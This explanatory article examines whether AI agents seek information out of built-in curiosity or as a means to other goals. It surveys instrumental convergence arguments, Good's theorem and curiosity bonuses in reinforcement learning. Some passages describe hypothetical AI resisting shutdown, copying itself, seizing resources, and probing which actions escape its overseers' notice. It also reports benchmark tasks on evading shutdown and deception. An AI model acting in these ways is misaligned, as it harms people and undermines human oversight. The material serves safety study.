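# Built-in Curiosity and Goal-Driven Information Seeking as AI Safety Hazards

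## Seeking information as a means and for its own sake

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that runs commands on a computer to carry out a user's request. Most agents act on incomplete knowledge, and many can learn more by opening a file, trying a command, or driving a robot into a room that no camera covers. This ability makes agents far more useful. But two agents may open the same file from different motives, and the distinction matters to people who work on AI safety because the motive affects what each agent does next and what would make it stop.

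Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example of seeking information only as a means. He has sometimes wanted to do something badly enough to read a mind-numbing book that would help, even though his curiosity drew him towards almost anything else.

*Instrumental information-seeking* means gathering information to help achieve another goal, as Byrnes did. *Built-in curiosity* means an information-seeking tendency that designers put into an agent through its reward, objective or character training (training that aims to give a language model a stable personality). An agent can have both, and they can conflict.

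### Agents, rewards and exploration

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Natural curiosity*, by the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023), describes a loop in which the agent receives observations from its environment, infers from them what state it is in, and picks an action that leads to a new state. The agent's *policy* sets the probability of each action in each state. Many agents start with a policy of pressing buttons at random. *Reward* is a number the agent receives along with its observations, like points in a video game, and training strengthens behaviour that brings more of it.

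Reward often comes late. Suppose that picking up a key in a game earns nothing, while the door it opens two moves later is worth 100 points. The agent bridges the gap with an estimate of *value*, the total reward to which an action tends to lead, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₀ is the immediate reward, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards. E is the average over possible outcomes if the agent keeps following its policy, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, picking up the key has a value of 0.81 × 100, or 81, although it scores no points. The agent revises such estimates to fit its experience.

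An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. If the agent's final goal is a high score, getting the key is an instrumental goal, and the agent would have no reason to pick up the key if there were no door. Getting information can be either kind of goal.

A diner who orders the usual dish is exploiting past experience, while one who tries an unfamiliar dish, expecting it to be somewhat worse, is exploring. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge in order to learn their effects. An agent that never explores may settle on the first decent option and miss a better one. The simplest method, the ε-greedy policy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and the highest-valued action the rest of the time. At ε = 0.05, about one action in twenty is random. These random actions serve the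 programmer's aim of finding out what untried actions do, but the program itself has no such aim.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, can begin chess with only the rules and a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It corrects its valuations by playing millions of games against itself, until it reliably ranks the best move first in many positions. It is rewarded only for the results of its games, not for learning. Nagel uses incurious agents like this to argue that knowledge does not require curiosity.

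### Behaviour, drive and value

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, separates three things: the behaviour that curiosity produces in humans, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until they find an explanation; a drive like the human one, with its urges and satisfactions; and valuing inquiry as a final goal. He thinks a common argument about future AI conflates them. The argument is that a capable AI must learn a great deal about the world, that learning takes curiosity, and that the AI will therefore love discovery as people do.

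An AI system can seek information without a built-in drive to do so, because other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Soares compares this to survival. A robot that can plan will keep out of the road, even without anything like a fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee if a truck destroys it (an example that goes back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell). Similarly, a forecasting program could investigate an unexplained sensor reading solely because it worked out that the reading might spoil its forecast. Byrnes makes a similar point about chess. A program that plays to win learns how much the queen matters, so nobody has to give it a special drive to protect the queen.

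A drive also doesn't determine what an agent values. A person can feel a strong urge to read a stranger's letter while thinking its contents worthless, or leave a fortune to a library while finding study boring. In humans the urge and the value mostly go together, which is probably why people so easily infer one from the other.

The drive is still real, and Nagel collects cases of it in animals. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food explored the fresh bedding in their cages before touching food in plain sight, and rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed an electrified floor to reach new ground. Rhesus monkeys gave up juice to learn the result of a gamble even when they could not use the knowledge, and they gave up more as the odds came closer to even. People behave similarly. When the psychologists Hsee and Ruan left participants alone for four minutes with a box of trick pens,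 the participants clicked an average of 4.16 pens that might or might not give a shock, 1.69 that were harmless and 1.03 that were certain to give a shock.

These creatures give something up for information that has no immediate use, though it may help them later. In another experiment that Nagel describes, a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden exit. Rats raised among toys and tunnels got out within three minutes, but rats raised in bare cages did not. Evolution could favour a drive to explore because exploring helps on average, even if no rat understands the benefit. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) hold that organisms model the world in order to act in it, but they also list the intrinsic value of understanding among human goals.

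Engineers might install such a drive for much the same reason, and Byrnes expects that they will need to, at least early in training. His prediction about how people will build capable AI is compatible with Soares's argument, which is that an AI's need for knowledge doesn't show that it will value discovery for its own sake. Soares separately suspects that it won't. Anyone who thinks a future AI will value discovery this way needs evidence about how its makers train it and what the training does.

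### What it takes to want an answer

Philosophers have long treated curiosity as a desire to know. But such a desire seems to require a concept of knowledge, which small children and rats presumably lack. Dennis Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, avoids this problem by treating curiosity as a desire whose content is a question. A child who is curious where the ball went needs to be able to think about the ball and places, but not about knowing.

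Jane Friedman's *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2014) extends the idea to wondering, inquiry and suspended judgement. One can wonder *whether* the bus is late but not, in the same sense, *that* it is late. Friedman warns that grammar alone proves little, and bases the case on the failure of the rival accounts. Friedman adopts the usual treatment of questions, in which the possible answers exclude one another and together cover every case. Peter Carruthers applies the view to animals. On Carruthers's account, as Nagel reports it, a lost bee that flies in widening loops has an attitude with the content *where the hive is*, and needs no thoughts about its own mind.

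Two papers dispute this account. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends a refined version of the desire to know. The more recent *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains curiosity without desires to know or questions. It points out that a young rat gets to know a maze gradually, whereas almost any landmark would answer the question "What is near here?" It proposes instead that signals of ignorance make investigative movements, such as sniffing and approaching, attractive in themselves, and that learning then rewards these movements.

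This dispute matters less for artificial agents than it might seem to, because a rough test can draw on all sides. An agent wants an answer, in a sense that implies nothing about feelings, if it is sensitive to a difference it cannot yet make out, this sensitivity moves it to act in ways that would reveal the difference, and finding out removes the motive. A thermostat fails the test because it reads the temperature but never acts in order to read it. The ε-greedy program also fails, since it explores at random. Merely considering possibilities is not enough either. *Wondering on and with Purpose* (2022) argues that wondering about a question need not involve any desire for the answer.

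Whitcomb argues that only knowledge satisfies curiosity. Feeling that you have the answer doesn't satisfy it, just as a pill that made a starving person feel well fed wouldn't satisfy their hunger. Carruthers sometimes writes as though any belief that fits the question would be enough, and Nagel raises the related worry that false beliefs can fit it too. AI designers face the same problem, because an agent that stops searching whenever its uncertainty falls can end up confident in a wrong answer.

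The test so far covers both motives, since a detective may badly want to know who committed a crime for the sake of the fee. Daniel Friedman's *Intentions and Inquiry* puts an intention to answer a question, rather than curiosity or wonder, at the centre of inquiry, which describes the reader of the dull book well. Schmitt and Lahroodi call curiosity a "motivationally original" desire to know, meaning that it doesn't depend on another desire for its force. The practical way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether the seeking continues when the information has no further use. The instrumental reader shuts the dull book if the project it was for falls through, while Hsee and Ruan's participants clicked the pens without having any project.

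Carruthers doubts that there is a sharp line between curiosity and instrumental inquiry. On his view, the mind evaluates curiosity against long-standing interests and instrumental inquiry against current goals, so the two differ in degree. Nagel asks in reply what long-standing interest in pens the participants could have had. That is a good reply for the pens, but it works less well for a scientist whose curiosity has developed around a career, and an artificial agent could easily be a similar mixed case.

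### What "built-in" describes

Suppose a designer gives a game-playing agent one extra point for each room it enters for the first time. This is a simple curiosity bonus, which is extra reward in training for novelty, surprise or learning. In this first sense, "built-in" means that the curiosity is a term in the training reward, which the designer can read and delete in the code.

Training may give the agent a goal of finding new rooms, in which case it will plan how to reach them and look for a window if someone locks the door. Or it may give the agent only a habit of opening doors. Nagel's contrast between two styles of learning shows how an agent could acquire only the habit. A *model-free* agent stores values for particular actions in familiar states, like a driver who takes the usual motorway exit without thinking. A *model-based* agent consults an internal map, so if it learns that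 the exit is closed, it can plan a route it has never driven. A model-free explorer might keep opening doors long after the rooms behind them contained nothing new.

The reward term, the goal and the pattern can each occur without the others. An agent rewarded only for its score may open every door it meets because doors tend to have keys behind them. A curiosity bonus may have little lasting effect on an agent that runs out of new rooms early in training. And an agent could come to seek information as an end even if its reward never included a term for it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but some humans care more about number theory than about having children.

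Nagel follows the field's usual convention that the reward defines the agent's goal. This is harmless for AlphaZero but hides too much when the question is safety, because developers often stop computing the reward after training, and the agent then acts on whatever it learned. Reading the code is enough to find the reward term, and ordinary observation is enough to find the pattern, but testing whether the agent has the goal requires changing its circumstances, by locking the door or making the information useless, and seeing whether it finds another way.

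### What counts as a hazard

Here, a hazard is a way in which gathering information could harm the agent, other people, or people's ability to oversee the agent. A robot that drives into a stairwell to map it and breaks an axle has harmed itself. Curiosity could also harm others. Byrnes imagines an AI outside a burning house that cares about the man inside but hesitates because it is also very curious about what people do when they are on fire. An agent with no curiosity could do as much harm. If its goal were to develop a better drug, it might test doses on patients without their consent.

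Harm to oversight is easier to miss than physical harm. Oversight means that people can see what an agent does, correct it and shut it down. An agent that tests which of its actions set off an alarm may cause no injury or damage, but still learn which actions its overseers will not notice.

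## Why most goals give a reason to gather information

A burglar and a bridge engineer want very different things, but knowing more about a structure helps both. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, called *convergent instrumental goals*, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. If gathering information is one of them, instrumental information-seeking will appear in agents whose designers never asked for it.

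### The argument from convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His opening example is a chess-playing robot that, he wrote, would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless special precautions were taken. The closest he comes to a general drive to gather information is a drive of goal-seeking systems to model their own operation. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website, Self-Aware Systems, explains this drive. A system that sets out to redesign itself needs a precise model of its design, and especially of its *utility function*, the scoring of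 outcomes that represents its goals.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom argued that even if we know nothing about an agent's final goal, we can name things that would raise its chances of success, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often add information as a separate item.

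For information, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent chooses whichever action it expects to serve its final goals best.
2. It is uncertain about some fact that affects which action that is.
3. It could make an observation that might change its choice.
4. The expected improvement is larger than everything the agent would give up to make the observation.
5. All of this holds for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.

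If the premises are true, agents with a wide range of goals will gather information. A mathematical proof can show that the expected improvement from information is never negative, but not that it is worth what the agent gives up to get it. Much of the disagreement about convergence is about how much the agent has to give up.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to repair a pump that has either fault A, with probability 0.6, or fault B, with probability 0.4. It has time for only one repair. A working pump is worth 1 and a broken one is worth 0. Without more information, the agent should repair A, for an expected value of 0.6. If it could first run a perfect test, it would always repair the right fault, and the expected value would rise to 1. The *value of information* is the expected gain in achieving one's goals from learning something before choosing, which here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

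Information has instrumental value only if it might change what the agent does. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, so it is worth 0.2. A test that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would repair A whatever the result. Even when the test indicates B, fault A is still more likely (0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 against 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22).

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Write P(s) for the probability of state s, and u(a, s) for the utility of taking action a in that state. An agent that chooses now can expect

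V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

An agent that first observes a result e, updates its probabilities and then chooses can expect

V₁ = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

Let a\* be the action that looks best now. If the agent makes the observation and then does a\* whatever the result, this plan is worth exactly V₀, because the updated probabilities average out to the present ones: Σₑ P(e) P(s | e) = P(s). But the agent can instead pick the best action after each result, which is at least as good as a\* by the updated probabilities. Every term of V₁ is therefore at least as large as the matching term for a\*, so V₁ ≥ V₀. The two are equal only if a\* is still among the best actions after every result that might occur.

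### Agents with unknown goals

The proof holds for any utility function, so it matters to people who worry about AI systems with unknown goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes this connection explicit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He describes an agent's situation by the *lotteries* available to it. Each plan the agent could follow produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. In Tarsney's simplest sense of power, an agent gains power when it keeps every lottery it had and adds new ones.

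Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore it and take the same action whatever it learns. In the pump case, repairing A gives a 0.6 chance of a working pump, repairing B gives a 0.4 chance, and randomising between them gives any chance in between. With the perfect test, the agent can get any chance from 0 to 1 by following the test, doing the opposite, or randomising between the two. A saboteur who has to make one repair and wants the pump to stay broken therefore gains exactly as much from the test as an honest mechanic.

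Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike, allows any pattern of utilities, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything. He defines three strengths of convergence. Something is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose an option with more of it as an option with less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. He proves that a strictly larger set of lotteries is strictly convergent, and that a set larger in every direction is absolutely convergent.

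The theorems assume at least three outcomes, but the pump example shows the difference with two, a working pump and a broken one. If the agent must make a repair, the test lets it make either outcome more likely, so it will want the test whether its goal is to fix the pump or break it. If the agent may also walk away, an agent that wants the pump broken can already guarantee that, so the test doesn't help it. If it then tosses a coin to decide whether to test, and the two goals are equally likely, the chance that the agent takes the test is 75%.

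### Conditions on the theorem

An agent that can take the perfect test should give up as much as 0.4 for it, but no more. Tarsney grants that information is almost never free, but thinks the result about free information is still informative, as results about infinitely repeated games are.

Good's proof also assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. Often it also changes what other people do. A manager who asks every employee whether they plan to leave may prompt some of them to start looking for another job. Suppose the pump's owner dislikes strangers opening it and, with probability r, notices the test and takes the pump away. Testing is then worth 1 − r, which is better than guessing only if r is below 0.4.

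J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a stranger exception. An agent that wants only paperclips can hand over one paperclip or keep it at the last step of a game. A predictor read the agent's program before the game began, and has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over. Once the agent knows what the predictor did, it has no reason to hand one over, so it won't, and an accurate predictor will have given it nothing. An agent that doesn't know, and that treats its own choice as evidence of the prediction, will hand one over and find that it has the 100. The agent should therefore be willing to give up 90 paperclips beforehand to stay ignorant, because it ends with 9 instead of 0. An agent that could bind itself to hand one over would not need to avoid the information, and would end with 99.

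Another assumption is that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this assumption substantive, and he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will force agents to satisfy it. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to expected utility theory in which rational agents may give extra weight to bad outcomes, and she has shown that such agents can have good reason to decline free evidence.

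The pump example can show how if we add a third option and make the test less reliable. Replacing both parts is certain to work, but takes so long that it is worth only 0.8. The free test has an even chance of pointing to A. If it does, A is 90% likely to be the faulty part, and if it doesn't, A is 30% likely to be. An expected-utility maximiser takes the test. Half the time it then repairs A, which has an expected value of 0.9, and half the time it replaces both parts, which is worth 0.8, so the average is 0.85.

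A cautious agent might weight each increase in value by the square of its chance of doing at least that well. If the test points to A, this agent will gamble on repairing A, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to it, because replacing both parts is worth only 0.8. Before the test, though, the plan to test and then act this way offers a 95% chance of at least 0.8 and a 45% chance of 1, which is worth 0.95² × 0.8 + 0.45² × 0.2, or about 0.76. By its own standard, the agent does better to replace both parts without testing, because it can foresee that testing would lead it to take a gamble it now considers too risky. As with Gallow's paperclips, the problem disappears if the agent can commit itself in advance.

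These exceptions don't make information-seeking rare. An agent that reads an error log before editing a program roughly meets all the conditions. The conditions no longer hold if it breaks into someone's server to read the log, because the break-in takes effort and its victims may react.

### From worth having to worth taking

The claim that information can't hurt an agent is much weaker than the claim that the agent will take it at other people's expense. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He adds that we can't assume costs will be low for a very capable AI. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming its costs are low means assuming something about its desires.

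David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. For example, Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

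What would close the gap for information? Let V be the value of the information, c the agent's own cost (including any punishment it expects), h the harm to others, and w the weight that the agent's goals give to that harm. Taking the information beats going without it only if

V > c + w·h

Suppose the pump test costs the agent nothing but wrecks a neighbour's equipment, a harm of 0.5. The agent will run the test if 0.4 is greater than 0.5w, that is, if the weight w is below 0.8. If the neighbour would instead provide the same readings for a fee of 0.1, wrecking the equipment is the better choice for the agent only if w is below 0.2.

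Even without malice or curiosity, an agent therefore has reason to take information in ways that harm others when the information could change a choice that matters to it, its goals give little weight to the harm, it expects few consequences for itself, and it has no harmless source nearly as good. When w = 0, the harm has no effect on its decision, and only the consequences it expects for itself and the alternatives it has can restrain it.

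### Which objections reach information

Gallow's main objection is formal, and it applies to gathering information. He lets an agent's random desires cover everything about how the world goes, including the agent's own actions. In any one-off choice, such an agent is just as likely to prefer one action as another, and it may even prefer not to know the future. Tarsney excludes this possibility by assuming that agents care only about final outcomes. He concedes that if agents can like or dislike actions for their own sake, nothing is absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike gathering information for its own sake than to like it, and the usefulness of the information may still make the agent more likely to gather it.

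Gallow's results for choices made in stages support the same conclusion. He considers an agent that can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on. He shows that the agent will probably wait, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. In general, his agents tend towards choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't apply this to information, but an agent that tests the pump before choosing between two repairs has four plans, because it can choose either repair for each of two test results, whereas an agent that repairs it without testing has two.

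Tarsney and Gallow do disagree about cognitive enhancement, which Tarsney counts as a way of acquiring information. Gallow finds no bias towards it and suggests that it may leave more to chance, because the agent can't know what it will choose once it thinks better. The pump example makes this less convincing. Before the test, the agent doesn't know which repair it will make either, and that ignorance does no harm because the later choice will serve the same goal. Gallow's worry matters if the enhancement might change the agent's goals as well as its abilities, but Tarsney assumes that it won't.

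In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin focuses on resources and says that his argument extends to power and influence. He argues that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative action. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but he finds this alarming only if agents often face that choice, which we could prevent by making moderate resources easy to get. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources often doesn't promote an agent's goal. If Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, for example, having a million dollars helps him no more than having one.

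His point also applies to how much information an agent will seek. Someone who wants gum has a reason to find out whether the shop is open, but not to map every shop in the city. The value of information also has a limit that the value of resources lacks, since no inquiry can be worth more than knowing everything relevant. In the pump example, that limit is 0.4, and after a perfect test a second test is worth nothing. The limit is far higher for open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. Sharadin replies that even for these goals, pursuing extreme quantities is harder and riskier than pursuing moderate ones, so the attempt may not be worthwhile.

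Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Having more money than you need doesn't make the world more like one in which you have bought gum, so on this account the extra money doesn't promote that goal. But reading a test result plainly helps you fix a broken pump, even though it doesn't make the pump any less broken. Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually combine it with one based on probability. They have to, because similarity alone can't explain why information helps.

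Some of Thorstad's objections apply only to arguments about seeking power. One is aimed at theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and in particular by not being shut down. Thorstad adds a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among for ever but never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents should go there and stay. If that conclusion is absurd, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. This objection doesn't affect Good's theorem, which involves no such counting and applies separately to each agent that maximises expected utility.

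Thorstad's other objection is about where goals come from, and it applies more widely. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap those numbers on paper, but that doesn't show he could easily have had the opposite values. Similarly, a trained AI's goals are not drawn at random. This counts against predictions that assume random goals, including predictions about information, and it is directly relevant to w. Thorstad thinks capable systems will learn enough about morality to reject the worst options, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about an atrocity may be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task, when the harm is small and the information useful.

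### What the result cannot predict

Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 0.25, leaving the other nine at about 0.083 each. An agent that finds every outcome fine except one disaster prefers to eliminate the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with about 0.92 from the second option. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it an expected utility of 0.25, compared with about 0.11 from the first option. Nobody can predict which option an unknown agent will take without knowing more about how it got its goals.

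If an agent can get only one of two reports, one about a danger and one about an opportunity, its choice also depends on what it wants. But if it can get both without giving anything up, we can predict that it will welcome both.

According to Tarsney, instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any goal makes such power attractive. It predicts less in a world like the present one, where no one can hope for that much power and pursuing it is very risky. He doesn't argue that the final goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and he allows that training might predictably make systems averse to seeking power.

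### A test on trained models

Experiments might settle some questions that the theorems leave open. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. The last and longest stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance to maths problems, and rewards the correct ones. Since this stage pushes the model towards an objective, one might expect convergent goals to appear there.

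The researchers took copies of the model saved at 16 points in training and gave each one the same 76 written tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it is asked for its plans, including any steps that humans might not notice. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and the researchers counted the responses that scored 0.5 or more.

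| Point in training | Share of responses counted |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such responses and 3 started. The paper's abstract and body give different p-values for the fall, but all are 0.03 or lower. The researchers tested a larger model of the same family only at the two ends, and its rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The direction of change looks more reliable than the levels. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% at the peak.

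Thus more reinforcement learning did not steadily produce more of this behaviour, at least in this family of models. But the study provides almost no evidence about information-seeking, because none of its six categories is about gathering information. Hacking comes closest, since people often break into systems to learn what is in them, but the model had no system to break into, and the judge scored what the model wrote about such actions. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. Such rewards could easily give it an incentive to gather information, because a model that has to fix a program it hasn't seen will earn more reward if it learns to read the files first.

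### Investigating without a taste for discovery

Even if information is a convergent goal, curiosity need not be, since an AI can seek information without a drive to do so. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI could instead estimate the value of information and act on the estimate.

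Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable mind could plan for useful discoveries it can't foresee. They are answering the objection that some discoveries defy calculation. For example, you might dig up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find treasure, though no list of possible answers and their benefits would have told you to dig. They say the mind could study past cases in which idle investigation led to something useful, form the general concept of information that proves useful for reasons nobody could foresee, and set a policy. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. If one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 100, each patch is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should dig whenever the value it gives up by digging is less than that. It can then revise these figures as it learns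 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent that calculates when information is worth gathering could do better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, and the equations that explain it often bore students. Such an agent would also know when to stop investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would keep making the best one until the end of time, without getting bored.

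In their view, an agent like this has no more reason to give itself a love of discovery than a driver has to take a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. They think a superintelligence would most likely use pure calculation to decide what to investigate, though they don't consider this certain. They also think that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it.

The argument is persuasive for a mind that already has a long record to learn from, but an agent at the start of training can't estimate the value of a kind of discovery it has never made. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about what is worth investigating, but they doubt these would look much like human curiosity.

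## How curiosity is built into artificial agents

An agent that has just started training has no record from which to estimate what exploring is worth, so designers often pay it to explore. The usual method adds a bonus to the reward at each step t:

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

Here eₜ is the reward for the task, such as points in a game, and iₜ is the curiosity bonus. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) separates methods that use both from those in which the agent explores for the bonus alone.

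The crudest bonus gives the agent one point for each new room. A smoother version gives 1/√n points for the nth visit to a room, or 1 point for the first visit, 0.71 for the second and 0.5 for the fourth. Both work only if the program can tell when the agent has been somewhere before. A camera hardly ever records exactly the same picture twice, so an agent that counted pictures would treat almost everything as new. Designers therefore need another way to measure what is new to the agent.

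### Rewarding surprise

One way is to make the agent predict what its action will lead to, and pay it when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this bonus as

iₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

The agent sees xₜ, takes the action aₜ and then sees xₜ₊₁. The function φ reduces what the agent sees to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the features that followed. The less probable the outcome, the larger the bonus. In practice the researchers used the squared distance between the features that the model predicted, f(xₜ, aₜ), and the actual ones:

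iₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Suppose an agent pushes a door in an unfamiliar game, and φ describes each screen with only two numbers. The model predicts (0.2, 0.5), but the next screen has the features (0.8, 0.1), so the bonus is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The program then trains the model on this step and trains the policy to favour actions that brought large bonuses. The next time the agent pushes the door, the model predicts (0.7, 0.2) and the bonus is only 0.02, so the agent would now get a larger bonus by trying something else.

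This bonus rewards the agent for any outcome the model predicts wrongly, whether or not the outcome matters to anyone or the agent could ever have predicted it. The choice of φ also affects what the agent is curious about. When Burda and colleagues had the model predict raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Another method learns its features by training a network to work out which action came between two screens. These features capture what the agent can affect but may leave out important things it can't.

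The 2018 study was the first large test of what agents do when curiosity is their only reward. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. The researchers recorded game scores but didn't use them in training. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive, and the signal would have revealed this.

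The curious agent still scored more than an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games when it used the features based on actions, and in 70% when it used features from an untrained random network. The agent playing Mario reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When a curious agent controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they were not penalised for it. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that it no longer surprised them.

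Curiosity does not reliably lead agents to do what people want. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play, which is a low standard. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games so that players who do well see new things. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also makes the pattern of the remaining bricks harder to predict. Chemical plants are not designed this way, and the most surprising action an operator could take in one may also be the most harmful.

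### The noisy television

In the *noisy-television problem*, an agent that earns a bonus for surprise gets stuck watching random static on a television. It can't predict the next picture however long it watches, so the bonus never runs out. A fair coin has the same effect on a smaller scale. An agent that knows the coin is fair still gives each result a probability of ½, so every toss brings a surprise of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. An orderly process can also hold the agent's attention if the agent's model is too simple to capture it or the agent can see only part of it.

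Burda and colleagues tested this idea in a nine-room maze with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, though some agents learned to reach the reward consistently after much longer training.

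The problem has also arisen unintentionally. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a surprise bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of moves apart. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, they made the game sometimes repeat the previous action. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, and it kept earning a bonus for this uncertainty. Its final score averaged 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

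### Bonuses that discount noise

The same paper introduced *random network distillation*, which replaces the question "What will happen next?" with one that always has a definite answer. The designers create a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never change it. They then train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output for each screen the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's error:

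iₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁; θ) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here f is the target, f̂ is the predictor and θ stands for the predictor's weights. If the target outputs (0.3, −0.9) for the first view of a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2), the bonus is 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53. The bonus falls as the agent sees more rooms like that one. The target's output can be arbitrary because the error only has to show how little the predictor has been trained on similar screens. The researchers checked this by training a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of another digit. Its error on new pictures of the other digit fell as the number of examples of that digit rose.

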